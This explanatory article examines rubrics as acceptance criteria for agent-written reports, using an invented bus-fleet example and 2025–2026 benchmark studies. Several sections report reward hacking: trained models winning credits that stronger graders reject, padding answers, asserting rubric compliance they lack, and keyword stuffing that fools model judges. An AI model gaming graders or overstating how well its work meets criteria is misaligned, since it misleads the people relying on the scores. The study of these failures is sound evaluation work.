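# Rubrics and checklists as acceptance criteria for reports, research and other agent work that no test can check

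## What rubrics and checklists do when no test can run

A rubric is a list of requirements, usually weighted, against which someone scores a piece of work. A checklist is the simplest kind of rubric, in which the reader either ticks each requirement or leaves it blank. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to educational measurement, where rubrics turned implicit judgements of quality into written criteria that different examiners could apply. Developers of large language models have since adopted rubrics, first to evaluate what their models write and later to train the models.

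People now also use rubrics when they hand a whole piece of work to an AI agent, a language model that plans a task and carries it out with tools such as web search. The delegator, the person or organisation that commissions the work, must decide whether to accept the deliverable, the finished piece that the agent hands over. Delegators can run tests on a computer program but not on a report, review, memo or analysis, so for these they often use a rubric to decide.

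### Why code can pass a test and a report cannot

Someone who orders a program that computes bus timetables can write down some inputs and the expected outputs, run the program and compare. Tests miss cases that their author did not think of, but they examine the program's actual behaviour, and the verdict does not depend on who runs them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics and coding, where a final answer or a test suite can settle correctness, with open-ended answers, whose quality depends at once on factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning.

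Checking a price in a report means finding the contract or tender, and checking the report's conclusion means following the argument from the figures to the advice, which two competent readers may judge differently. LangChain's *Deep Agents*, a page about a software kit for building agents, describes a code rewrite as finished when the test suite passes and a report as "complete when every required section is covered". Coverage is the weaker check. Passing tests show that the program behaves as required in the tested cases, but coverage, the share of required elements that appear in the deliverable, counts elements whether or not they are correct.

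When no test can run, a rubric still relies on judgement, but it splits one large judgement into many small ones and defines them before the work arrives. Each requirement is an item, and its weight is the number of points it carries. A grader, either a person or a model, decides whether the deliverable meets each item. In the form that Chen and colleagues call atomic, every item is a yes-or-no proposition, so the grader does not rate how fully the deliverable meets it.

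Rubric items differ in what a "yes" establishes. A presence item is met when something appears in the text, whether or not it is right. A correctness item is met only when what the text says is true or soundly derived. A penalty item has a negative weight, so it deducts points when a named fault appears. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates presence from correctness in 8,160 yes-or-no checks built from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports. Its completeness score records only whether a required analysis is in the text, not whether its facts or reasoning are right. The validity of the argument is assessed separately. The rubrics also name faults in advance. For example, where a comparison with named competitors is required, a report that gives an industry average instead gets no credit for that comparison.

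### The score, and an invented example

The usual score adds up the weights of the items that the deliverable meets, subtracts the penalties, and divides by the sum of the positive weights:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,g_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$, and $g_i$ is 1 if the grader finds that the item's description holds and 0 if not. Penalty items have negative weights, so each fault lowers the numerator and leaves the denominator unchanged. A deliverable scores 100% if it meets every positive item and triggers no penalty, and below zero if its penalties outweigh the points it earns.

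The following example is invented. A city runs 200 diesel buses and asks an agent for a report on whether to replace them with electric ones. The city's transport office writes this rubric:

| Item (invented example) | Weight | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| States the purchase cost per bus | 3 | presence |
| States the running cost per km | 3 | presence |
| Discusses range in winter | 2 | presence |
| Discusses charging sites | 2 | presence |
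| Cites at least 15 sources | 2 | presence |
| Has an executive summary | 1 | presence |
| Names two risks | 2 | presence |
| Makes a recommendation that the cost comparison supports | 5 | correctness |
| **Total** | **20** | |

Suppose the agent's report has all the listed parts but recommends replacing the whole fleet at once, even though its own cost comparison favours keeping most of the diesel buses for now. The grader notices the contradiction and gives no credit for the last item, so the report scores 15/20, or 75%.

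The report scored 75% despite getting wrong the one thing the city wanted to know. Most readers would take 75% to mean a decent report with some weak spots. The grader applied the rubric correctly, and the recommendation had the largest weight of any item, but that was only a quarter of the total. The remaining items check only whether something is present, so the report gets its 3 points for the purchase cost whether or not the figure is right. If the office added a penalty of −4 for citing a source that does not exist, and the report cited one, the score would drop to 11/20, or 55%. Without that penalty, the invented source helps the report earn its 15 points.

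Real rubrics can have the same arithmetic. *Autorubric* (2026) describes the rubrics of ResearcherBench, a set of 65 research questions with 931 rubric items. AI researchers wrote the items and weighted them from 1 to 3. Only 14% of the items carry weight 3, which is for core findings; 51% carry weight 2 and 35% carry weight 1. Across all the questions, core findings therefore hold a little under a quarter of the points. Answers that missed all of them but met every other item would score about 77% overall.

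### Two rubrics in wide use

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own rubric written by physicians. Each rubric item is worth between −10 and +10 points and belongs to one of five headings: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*).

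One worked case concerns a clinician whose patient with haemophilia keeps bleeding while their blood pressure drops. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help within the first two sentences and takes away 10 for failing to send the user to emergency care. It gives 7 points if the answer "mentions fluid resuscitation" and 8 for recommending factor replacement with a specific dose. The answer under test mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never said to call for help. It earns 7 points and loses 10 on these four items, for a score of −3 out of a possible 25, or −12%.

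Accounts differ on what happens to such a negative score. Ravichandran and colleagues raise it to zero immediately, whereas *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) keeps it and limits only the average over all conversations to between 0 and 1. Under the second procedure, a dangerous answer lowers the average more than a useless one does.

Any mention of fluids meets the 7-point item, and the 8-point item, as written, requires a specific dose but not a correct one. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort HealthBench's items by what each one checks, and items that give credit for the presence of something held 76.1% of the weight. The share was 90.2% in the machine-generated medical and science rubrics they also studied. This category is broad, however, and includes items that require one particular statement, which a physician may well have confirmed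 was true beforehand.

*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) is a current counterpart for long research reports. It has 132 tasks in 22 fields and 9,430 yes-or-no items, about 71 per task, on information recall, analysis and presentation. A language model extracted candidate items from investigative articles by experts, and people revised them, with more than 400 hours of expert review. The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) gives the grading rules. An item passes only if the report contains the required fact or inference, with any required number matched explicitly, and the overall score is the share of items passed per task, averaged across tasks. The agent sees neither the rubric nor the expert article, and an item whose supporting sentence cites that article counts as −1.

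In January 2026 Li and colleagues found that no system met half of the items. Later that year the LongCat team tested its own system against products from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported overall scores between 46.7% and 51.4%. The highest score on Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II*, a public leaderboard with slightly fewer tasks, is 56.1%. In the LongCat team's test, all four systems met over 80% of the presentation items, but none met more than 47% of the information recall items, which check whether a report contains the facts that the experts thought necessary.

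The benchmark *ResearchRubrics* (2025) has more than 2,500 rubric items that experts wrote by hand. For another benchmark, *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) automatically generated 44,102 items from Wikipedia for 144 cases.

People who write such a benchmark have the expert article, so they can put the right answer into a rubric item and check that the report is correct, not just that it gives an answer. A delegator lacks this advantage. The transport office in the bus example commissioned its report because it did not know the answer. It can ask for a purchase cost, but it cannot write the correct figure into the rubric. Unless it finds another way to establish what is true, its items will tend to check only whether an answer is present.

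### Grader error and rubric gap

Every verdict on the bus report was correct, but adding them up produced a misleading score of 75%. A score can also be wrong because of a problem with individual items. This can happen in two ways, and it matters which one has occurred.

A grader error occurs when the grader credits an item that the deliverable does not meet, or refuses one that it does. If the invented bus report mentions that cold weather affects batteries but not how far a bus can drive in January, a grader that ticks "discusses range in winter" has misapplied a sound item. A rubric gap is a fault in the deliverable that no item covers, so even a perfect grader would miss it. For example, a diesel price from years ago would make the report's comparison with electric buses worthless, but the rubric has no item on the age of the data.

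A better grader, or a second one, reduces grader error but does not fix a rubric gap. Addressing a gap requires new rubric items or a rubric-free reading, in which someone judges the whole deliverable without looking at the rubric. Gaps are also harder to notice than grader errors, because a second grader using the same rubric will agree with the first.

Mahmoud and colleagues examined the two problems, which they call "verifier failure" and "rubric-design limitations", separately. To find grader errors, they had one model grade answers against a rubric, then gave the same answers and rubric to three stronger models from different companies. They counted an error when the first model credited an item that all three others rejected. To find rubric gaps, they had the strong models compare pairs of answers with and without the rubric, and looked for cases where the preference flipped. They found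 both problems. A stronger grader made fewer errors, but judgements made with the rubric still differed from those made without it. The evidence is limited because the answers came from fairly small models and covered only medicine and science, and because the rubric-free judges were also models with their own blind spots. A flipped preference is a reason to suspect a gap in the rubric, but someone still has to read the answers to identify it.

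They also suggest that gaps are so common because nobody can list every way an answer might be misleading, bloated, overconfident or subtly false, even though a rubric's author can list the facts and sections it should contain.

### What pushes an agent towards the rubric

If the agent never sees a rubric and isn't trained on its scores, the rubric's errors and gaps do damage more or less at random. The damage is less random when developers train the agent on rubric scores, the delegator shows it the rubric along with the task, or the agent revises its draft against the rubric.

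In training, the model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and the procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Whatever earned the points becomes more likely too, even if it didn't deserve them. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, OpenAI trained its deep research product partly on open-ended tasks with rubric grading. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) compares several kinds of rubric as the training signal for a report-writing agent, and gets its best results from rubrics written by a model that was itself trained with reinforcement learning. It measures those results on DeepResearch Bench, which also scores reports against criteria and is the predecessor of DeepResearch Bench II. A delegator who uses an agent trained this way may see habits it learned from somebody else's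 rubric.

Showing the agent the rubric requires no training. Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, a guide from Anthropic, agree that it helps the agent aim better, but object that an agent that knows the criteria is still grading its own work. In the bus example, an agent that has read the criterion "at least 15 sources" can find fifteen, whether or not the argument needs them.

Commercial products now have agents revise their work against a rubric. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a procedure in which the delegator writes a description of the work and a rubric. A separate grader checks each draft, and the agent receives an explanation of what failed and tries again. The default limit is three rounds, and the maximum is twenty. LangChain's kit also repeats the cycle until the draft satisfies every criterion or a limit is reached.

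Nowicki and Bhat show one such run, on a real brief about the economics of fast charging for electric cars. The first draft met the requirements for five of seven topics. It described demand charges, the fees that a utility bases on peak power use, without giving a figure, and it cited a news site for a charging company's net loss. The second draft added the figure but cited a press release for the loss. The third cited the company's official filing and passed. The sourcing improved because the rubric spelled out what would count. Nowicki and Bhat note that any paragraph on demand charges would have passed if the rubric had only required that the brief "covers demand charges". This is a single demonstration by the product's maker, which used the rubric itself to measure success. The grader's feedback concerned the seven topics and the citations, so a fault anywhere else in the brief could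 have survived all three rounds.

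## How a report satisfies every item without substance

An agent needs only the words of the rubric item to write that cold weather shortens the range of an electric bus. Finding out whether the city's buses could finish their routes in January takes range measurements from a cold winter and the daily distance of each bus. An item that checks only whether the report mentions the effect of cold gives the same points for either. An agent that does the extra work gains nothing on that item and has less time for the others.

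Take "discusses range in winter" from the bus rubric, an item worth 2 points. Both of the following passages are invented.

> *Passage A.* Winter range is an important consideration for any electric fleet. Range can fall noticeably in low temperatures, and operators should allow for seasonal variation. With careful planning, the city can manage these effects.

> *Passage B.* The manufacturer quotes a range of 300 km at 20 °C. At −10 °C, heating and a cold battery cut that to about 190 km. On a normal weekday, 46 of the city's 200 buses drive further than that and would need to recharge around midday. The other 154 would finish the day without recharging.

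Both passages pass. Passage A is entirely about range in winter, so even a strict grader has to credit it, but it would fit a report on any city, and the transport office could not base any decision on it. Passage B tells the office which part of the fleet is a problem, but it would still pass if the agent had made up the 190 km. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert-level research reports, labels each of its 101 rubric items as either coverage or quality.

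Graders agree on presence items, which is one reason to write them anyway. When Wang and colleagues had two models grade the same financial reports, the models gave the same verdict on 85.4% of the presence checks. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.71. On ten general rules about flawed arguments, the median kappa was 0.16. The rules were vaguer than the checks and flagged problems less often, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a rubric author who keeps only the items that graders apply consistently will have a list that passage A can satisfy.

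### Points that stronger graders reject

The most detailed measurements of both grader error and rubric gaps come from Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and scientific questions, using rubric scores as the reward. Each run used a single grader, either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, or GPT-OSS-120B, which is much better. The three stronger models that rechecked the grading were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and their verdicts played no part in the training.

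Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the items that the training grader now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated what share of these new credits all three stronger graders rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,N_i\,J_i}{\sum_i w_i\,N_i}$$

$w_i$ is again the item's weight, $N_i$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J_i$ is 1 if all three stronger graders reject it. Restricting the rate to new credits shows what training is teaching the model at that moment. The rate is a low estimate because one lenient vote out of three removes an item from the count.

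With the weak grader, the share of newly won points that none of the stronger graders would have given rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The weak grader had seemed tolerable before training. On the untrained model's medical answers, it agreed with the majority of the three stronger graders on 82.9% of items and wrongly credited about one item in ten. But that model had not yet been trained against this grader. Testing a grader on ordinary answers can therefore overestimate how well it will grade answers optimised to score highly with it.

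Some of the improvement was real. In the medical run with the weak grader, the score from the three stronger graders rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36. Scores on HealthBench, the physician-written benchmark, similarly rose from 0.21 to a peak of 0.29, then fell to 0.28. The training grader's score kept rising, so anyone watching only that score would have had no reason to stop training.

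Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that works without a second grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. When this difference stopped shrinking, the score from the stronger graders had usually stopped rising too. The correlation between the two was at least 0.91 in every run. The method requires access to the model's internal probabilities, so it is more useful to developers than to people delegating work.

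### Three ways a grader gives too much credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited items. A language model wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each, and the researchers grouped the diagnoses into three types. The examples below are invented and use items that a bus rubric might contain.

| Type of grader error | Share | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| The item asks for several things and the grader accepts some of them | 36.0% | "States the purchase cost and the running cost": the report gives only the purchase cost |
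| The grader treats something implied as if the report had stated it | 34.6% | "Makes a recommendation": the report praises electric buses but never recommends anything |
| The grader accepts something related in place of what the item asks for | 29.4% | "Discusses charging sites": the report discusses charging speed |

The most common specific error, at 32.9% of all cases, was crediting an item of the form "A and B" when the answer contained only one of the two. A rubric's wording can even make this credit legitimate. The grading instructions in this experiment required only one example when an item introduced a list with "such as", "for example" or "including", so a report could meet "discusses charging sites, including depots and route ends" by mentioning only depots.

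The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the task of checking rubrics rather than from a particular model's weaknesses. That conclusion rests on only two graders and on a model's diagnoses of why other models went wrong.

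A model can also claim that its answer meets the rubric. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that did this more and more as training went on, even when the derivation or explanation that the rubric asked for was missing. Late in training, all eight of the model's answers to the same question received full marks in 41.2% of cases, so their scores no longer distinguished them. In the bus report, the equivalent would be "This recommendation follows directly from the cost comparison", which takes no effort to write and is aimed at the only correctness item in the office's rubric.

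### Keyword stuffing, then and now

Accepting a related topic in place of the required content resembles an old problem in web search, where page owners stuffed pages with search terms to rank higher. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this trick works on language models that rate how well a passage answers a search query. Each test passage was 100 random words with the query inserted at a random point, and the models rated it from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these passages a 3. It did so less often with two longer prompts, one of which asked for an explanation before the rating.

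GPT-4o, a newer model at the time, mostly resisted the nonsense. Real passages on the wrong subject, with the query added, misled every model more than random words did, though usually only to a rating of 1. Most of the larger models had agreed with human raters about as well as human raters agree with each other, so an ordinary agreement test would have missed this weakness.

Later models can still give credit for repeating the requester's words, and an agent that has read the rubric knows which words to repeat. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (2026), Vo, Sanderson and colleagues inserted the query into passages and counted how often two open models rated a passage higher than human raters had. The rate rose from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B. A filter meant to remove hidden instructions often left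 the query in place, because a search phrase does not look like an attack. The researchers could adapt the filter to catch exact copies of the query, but some reworded versions still got through. The study is preliminary, both models are well below the current frontier, and rating a passage for relevance is easier than checking a rubric item.

### Higher scores, worse answers

A stronger grader removed most of the false credits in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. To test whether the answers had also improved, they compared the medical model trained with that grader to the untrained model on 500 questions. The three strongest graders judged each pair of answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it.

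With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. These were the same three models reading the same answers, so a weak grader cannot explain the reversal. The ratings they gave without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the answers had changed (the last column comes from unrounded figures):

| Quality, rated without the rubric | Untrained | Trained | Change |
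|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, which is the quality that presence items reward. A better training grader reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In science, using the strong grader instead of the weak one cut the loss in overall quality from 1.65 points to 0.31, but the trained model still won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without the rubric.

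The rubrics may explain this. Presence items made up 90.2% of their weight. During training, the share of these items that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share met among items that penalise errors and unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Some of the largest gains were on items that are easy to satisfy. The share met rose from 25.6% to 60.4% for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, and from 35.0% to 58.4% for bare mentions of a topic. It rose less for items that required a specific statement, from 21.1% to 33.7%, and only from 36.2% to 39.1% for those that required the grader to check correctness.

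These rubrics were written with reasonable care. Items that required a specific statement, with the right answer given in the rubric, held almost half of the total weight, and items that required only a mention of a topic held only 3.3%. The model did learn to include more of the required facts, but it could surround them with false or irrelevant statements and lose almost no points, because so few items checked for them. A delegator who doesn't know the right answers, like the transport office, has to write a weaker rubric than these.

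The answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. As they met more presence items, they contained more factual claims and more wrong ones, but the proportion of wrong claims showed no relation to how many items they met. The extra errors seem to have come with the extra text. A reader still has more wrong claims to find and more text to search.

The same model showed a milder version of the pattern on HealthBench's questions. Completeness rose by 0.84 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.42 and overall quality by 0.24. The difference more likely comes from the questions than from HealthBench's rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench gives more weight to penalties and correctness, which would fit a smaller effect. But this can't explain the ratings given without a rubric, because HealthBench's rubrics weren't used in training or for those ratings.

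### Limits of the experiment, and later repeats

The main results come from a 7-billion-parameter model, small by current standards. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak grader on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters and saw the same growth in false credits, about 25 percentage points. They did not report the comparison with and without a rubric for those larger models. They ran each training setup only once, so chance differences between runs could have affected the results.

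The reference throughout was a panel of models. Medical and science experts had marked about 3,200 items in each field, and the panel matched them about as well as human experts match each other in comparable studies. That check covered only the marking of single items, not the overall preferences on which the reversal depends. The judges in the rubric-free comparison were also instructed to score conciseness and to rank a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. This is sensible, but it means the comparison applied a standard of its own, which works against the trained model. Mahmoud and colleagues also acknowledge that the link between presence items and falling quality is a correlation.

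*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) has since filled some of these gaps with results from models trained for medical consultations. Coverage rose by five points, while the appropriateness of the answers fell by 28 points, to less than half of its starting level. This happened at both model sizes and in every repeated run. Two judge models from different families, neither of which saw a rubric, also preferred the model without this training, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

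The best evidence on cause comes from Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, who changed the reward and kept the rest of the setup. With the usual coverage reward, judges preferred the trained model to the untrained one on only 10.6% of medical questions. The alternative reward also measures precision, $P$, the share of sentences in the answer that are both factually correct and needed for some rubric item. It combines precision with coverage, $R$, in a weighted harmonic mean:

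$$\text{reward}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P+R}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how much coverage counts relative to precision. If $\beta$ is 1, an answer with 90% coverage and 20% precision scores only 0.33, so adding loosely related sentences to try to meet another item can lower the reward. With this reward, the trained model covered about as much of the rubrics, its answers were less than half as long, and judges preferred it on 68.0% of the questions. The coverage-only reward therefore caused much of the damage. The experiment is not fully independent of the first, since Ryu and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter model, rubrics from the same collection and the same instructions for the rubric-free judges.

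### When the agent only reads the rubric

Most people who delegate work to an agent never train a model. They put the rubric in the instructions, and the agent reads it once. In an experiment run for another purpose, Mahmoud and colleagues gave the untrained model the rubric and told it to follow the criteria closely while staying truthful. Its score from the three stronger graders rose from 0.25 to 0.75 in medicine and from 0.30 to 0.65 in science. Training with the weak grader never raised the model's score above 0.38 when it answered without seeing the rubric.

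Reading the rubric was thus far more effective at meeting its items than hundreds of steps of training. All three strong graders accepted these credits, so few of them can be grader error. But nobody compared these answers with answers written without the rubric, so we don't know whether they got worse in the way the trained model's answers did.

The rubric gap also applies here because it doesn't depend on training. The bus report loses no points for its outdated diesel price, regardless of how the agent came to write it. The three types of grader error probably apply too, since they appeared in similar proportions throughout training.

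The rise from 39% to 65% doesn't carry over directly, because the model needed thousands of graded answers to drift towards what the weak grader would wrongly accept. An agent that reads a rubric once gets no such feedback, and one that revises its draft over several rounds gets a little. Whether a few rounds are enough to produce the same drift is an open question that the training experiments can't settle.

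### Evidence from research reports

The experiments so far used answers of at most a few pages. Long reports by research agents give a more mixed picture.

Crude padding doesn't seem to raise scores. Wang and colleagues lengthened 30 reports by 40%, either by duplicating paragraphs or by inserting material from an unrelated field. Neither change produced a detectable gain in the completeness score, although with so few reports they could only rule out effects above about 3 points out of 100. When they deleted the passages that answered a particular question, one grader's average score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21. Their grader must cite the passage that supports each "yes", which probably helps. They did not test text like passage A, which is on topic but empty, and deliberately written text of that kind would be a harder test. Longer reports did score higher in their data, possibly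 just because they contain more analysis.

Model graders also make mistakes that have little to do with padding. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) classified the errors models made when comparing research reports. In 7.7% of the errors, the grader mistook length, headings and visual formatting for depth. In 63.5%, it judged the reports on criteria other than those in the reference rubric.

False facts are easier to catch with a rubric than the argument about presence items might suggest. For 750 research questions, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) took a report and made a copy with three to five facts replaced by plausible errors, such as a wrong name or year. Rubrics written from the question alone failed to rank the original above the corrupted copy in 13.2% of the pairs, compared with 6.1% for rubrics built from evidence gathered beforehand. But this test counts any lower score for the corrupted copy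 as a success, and a delegator who has only one report can't tell that its score is slightly lower than it would be without the errors.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a study from finance, is the closest match to a delegator's situation. It took detailed rubrics from the style of two investment research firms and put them into the instructions for four commercial research agents. The agents wrote about the same companies and quarters as the firms' analysts, and their reports closely followed the structure of the professional ones. GPT-5 graded the reports from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). In the comparison with the first firm, the agents scored 2.00 to 2.09 for comprehensiveness, which includes appropriate depth, and the analysts scored 2.73. For analytical depth, the agents scored 2.40 to 3.00 and the analysts 3.73. The agents did better on stating and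 justifying their assumptions, where the best of them slightly outscored the analysts.

These agents were from 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap with professionals. The detailed rubric doesn't explain the agents' shallower analysis. In a preliminary comparison, Haque and colleagues found that agents could write more comprehensive reports with the rubric than with a short request. The rubric helped the agents structure their reports correctly, but their analysis still fell short of the professionals' work.

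## Writing items that test correctness and not only presence

The transport office has to rewrite the item "discusses range in winter" so that only the useful passage passes, and it can choose how strict to be.

### A scale of item strength

The table rewrites the winter item at five levels. All the items and passages are invented.

| Level | Item | A passage that passes | What may still be wrong |
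|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Topic | Discusses range in winter | "Range can fall noticeably in low temperatures." | The office learns nothing about its own buses |
| 2. Value | States the range at −10 °C in km | "At −10 °C the buses manage 260 km." | The agent may have made up the figure |
| 3. Right value | States a range at −10 °C between 180 and 200 km | "At −10 °C the buses manage 190 km." | The report may draw no conclusion from the figure |
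| 4. Derivation | Works out how many electric buses to order from the range at −10 °C and the city's record of daily distances | "46 of the 200 buses drive more than 190 km a day, so the city should order 154 electric buses now." | The range may be wrong, and the reader can't tell how much that matters |
| 5. Reversal | States how much lower the winter range would have to be to change the order, using the same distances | "At 170 km, another 30 buses would run out, and the order should shrink to 124." | The range may be wrong, but the reader knows what an error would cost |

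Items at the topic and value levels test only for presence, and they held most of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied. Items at the other three levels test correctness.

A report can pass at one level and fail at a lower one. Suppose an agent accepts the incorrect range of 260 km, correctly counts nine buses that drive further, and recommends ordering 191. Its report passes the derivation item but fails the right-value item. To write a right-value item, the rubric's author must know the range beforehand, but a derivation item only requires a grader who can follow the calculation. This makes derivation and reversal items especially useful to a delegator who doesn't know the answer.

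An item can sound strict and still check only that a topic is present. "Includes a sensitivity analysis" looks like a reversal item, but a grader could credit it for a sentence warning that results may vary with energy prices. Strict items take longer to write and grade, so they belong where the decision depends on the answer. A topic item is enough for the executive summary if the office only needs to know that the report has one.

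### Required elements present, content wrong

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, measured how much coverage and correctness can differ in the same texts. Their benchmark has 1,050 cases from 11 expert tasks, including summarising a lawsuit from its court filings, writing a clinical note and summarising a company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) report. Each task has a rubric designed by experts or based on an established professional protocol, and each case has a human-written reference text.

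The grading procedure, called CLEAR, fills in the rubric twice, like a form:

1. For each item, a model extracts everything relevant from the expert's text, or enters "N/A" if there is nothing.
2. A model does the same with the text under test.
3. A judge model compares the two entries for each item, in both directions.

In an invented example, the item is the purchase cost per bus. The expert's entry is "€480,000 without the charger" and the agent's is "€480,000". The item counts towards precision because everything in the agent's entry is also in the expert's. It doesn't count towards recall, which requires the agent's entry to contain everything in the expert's, because the agent didn't say that the cost excludes the charger. If the agent's entry were "€410,000", the item would count towards neither, but a coverage check would still tick it.

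Precision $P$ and recall $R$ are the shares of items that pass in each direction. The F1 score combines them in a harmonic mean, as in Ryu and colleagues' reward but with equal weights:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A hypothetical report that addresses all ten items on a list has 100% coverage, but if only four of the items count towards precision and two towards recall, its F1 is 27%.

The real results were similar. The models' texts included content for over 67% of the required elements, but the best average F1 was 26.8%, from Gemini 2.0 Flash, followed by GPT-4o at 26.5%. No model reached 8% on the hardest task, writing the statement of facts for a legal brief.

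On most tasks, coverage had a weak positive correlation with F1 score, but for the ESG summaries the correlation was negative. Ruan and colleagues suggest that a company's ESG report makes it clear which headings to fill in, but is so long that a model has difficulty finding the information that matters most to readers. Seeing every heading filled in would therefore have given a delegator no reason to trust the contents.

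The gap between 67% and 26.8% overstates how much was false. Incomplete entries lower F1 even when they are correct, and a true detail that the expert left out lowers precision. The ESG references average only 280 tokens (about 200 words) for 27 items, so longer answers could easily lose points this way. The comparison also relies on models at every step. Two judge models agreed closely on four of the tasks, with Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.89, but other judges agreed least with the main judge on the two legal tasks.

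The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The later conference version, *ExpertLongBench* (2026), covers 15 models, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, reaches 33.4%. Its abstract still describes the content as "far from correct". Newer models may well have narrowed the gap, but the public leaderboard was unavailable to check this in June 2026, when Hugging Face, its host, listed it as "Sleeping".

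Scores generally fell as items demanded more reasoning, but most models did worse on plain recall items than on items that required understanding. Ruan and colleagues think this is because the facts the recall items test rarely appear in training data. If so, an agent may find it harder to state an obscure value correctly than to reason from it, and a rubric with only derivation items would miss that weakness.

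### Coverage, quality and expert guidance

A rubric can also separate presence from merit by labelling its items. *DEER* labels 66 of its 101 items as coverage and 35 as quality. For example, one coverage item on the effects of a proposed policy or technology requires the report to discuss side effects or limitations. A related quality item requires it to analyse each effect in adequate detail and support the analysis with data, evidence or clear reasoning. The grader scores both items from 1 to 10.

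The labels don't correspond exactly to presence and correctness. A quality item for the introduction requires specific descriptions without excessive generalisation, but a false description can meet that requirement. The items closest to correctness are under analytical soundness, which includes calculation and reasoning. The deep research systems scored lower on analytical soundness than on presentation. OpenAI's product, as available in August 2025, averaged 7.51 for format and style, 5.33 for analytical soundness and 4.79 for fulfilling the request.

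The researchers tested whether such a rubric brings a model's judgement closer to an expert's. Two specialists rated each of 45 reports, and five models then judged the same reports with increasing amounts of help. The table gives averages over the five models. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the models agreed with each other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

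| What the model judge had | Correlation with experts | Same preference as experts between two reports | Agreement among models (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall rating | 0.63 | 68% | 0.46 |
| The main headings as well | 0.66 | 77% | 0.32 |
| The detailed items as well | 0.64 | 76% | 0.33 |
| Expert guidance on the task as well | 0.73 | 84% | 0.55 |
| *The two experts compared with each other* | 0.81 | 79% | |

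Adding the detailed items brought no improvement, but adding the expert guidance did. This guidance was a list of concrete statements about what an adequate report on that question must contain. The items still mattered, because the correlation dropped back to 0.63 when the researchers removed them and kept the guidance. With 45 reports, differences of a few hundredths mean little, but the result is a reason not to expect a longer list to produce better judgements. Many of the detailed items use words such as "adequate" and "sufficient", and the guidance defined these words for the question at hand.

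The experts could write that guidance because each task came from an exam question whose answer they had in front of them.

### Wording an item

The following rules come from the three types of grader error that Mahmoud and colleagues counted, not from an experiment that compared wordings. They are meant to leave the grader as little as possible to fill in.

**Each item should state one requirement.** Graders often credit "A and B" when only A is there, and they can treat a list after "including" as options to choose from. If the office needs the report to cover depots and route ends, it should write two items.

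Items should not use "mentions", "addresses", "discusses" or "covers", because an item with one of these verbs checks only whether a topic is present, whatever follows the verb. For example, "addresses the cost of charging" can become "states the cost of charging per km at the city's night tariff". "Calculates", "compares" and "recommends" also work if the item says what the report should calculate or compare.

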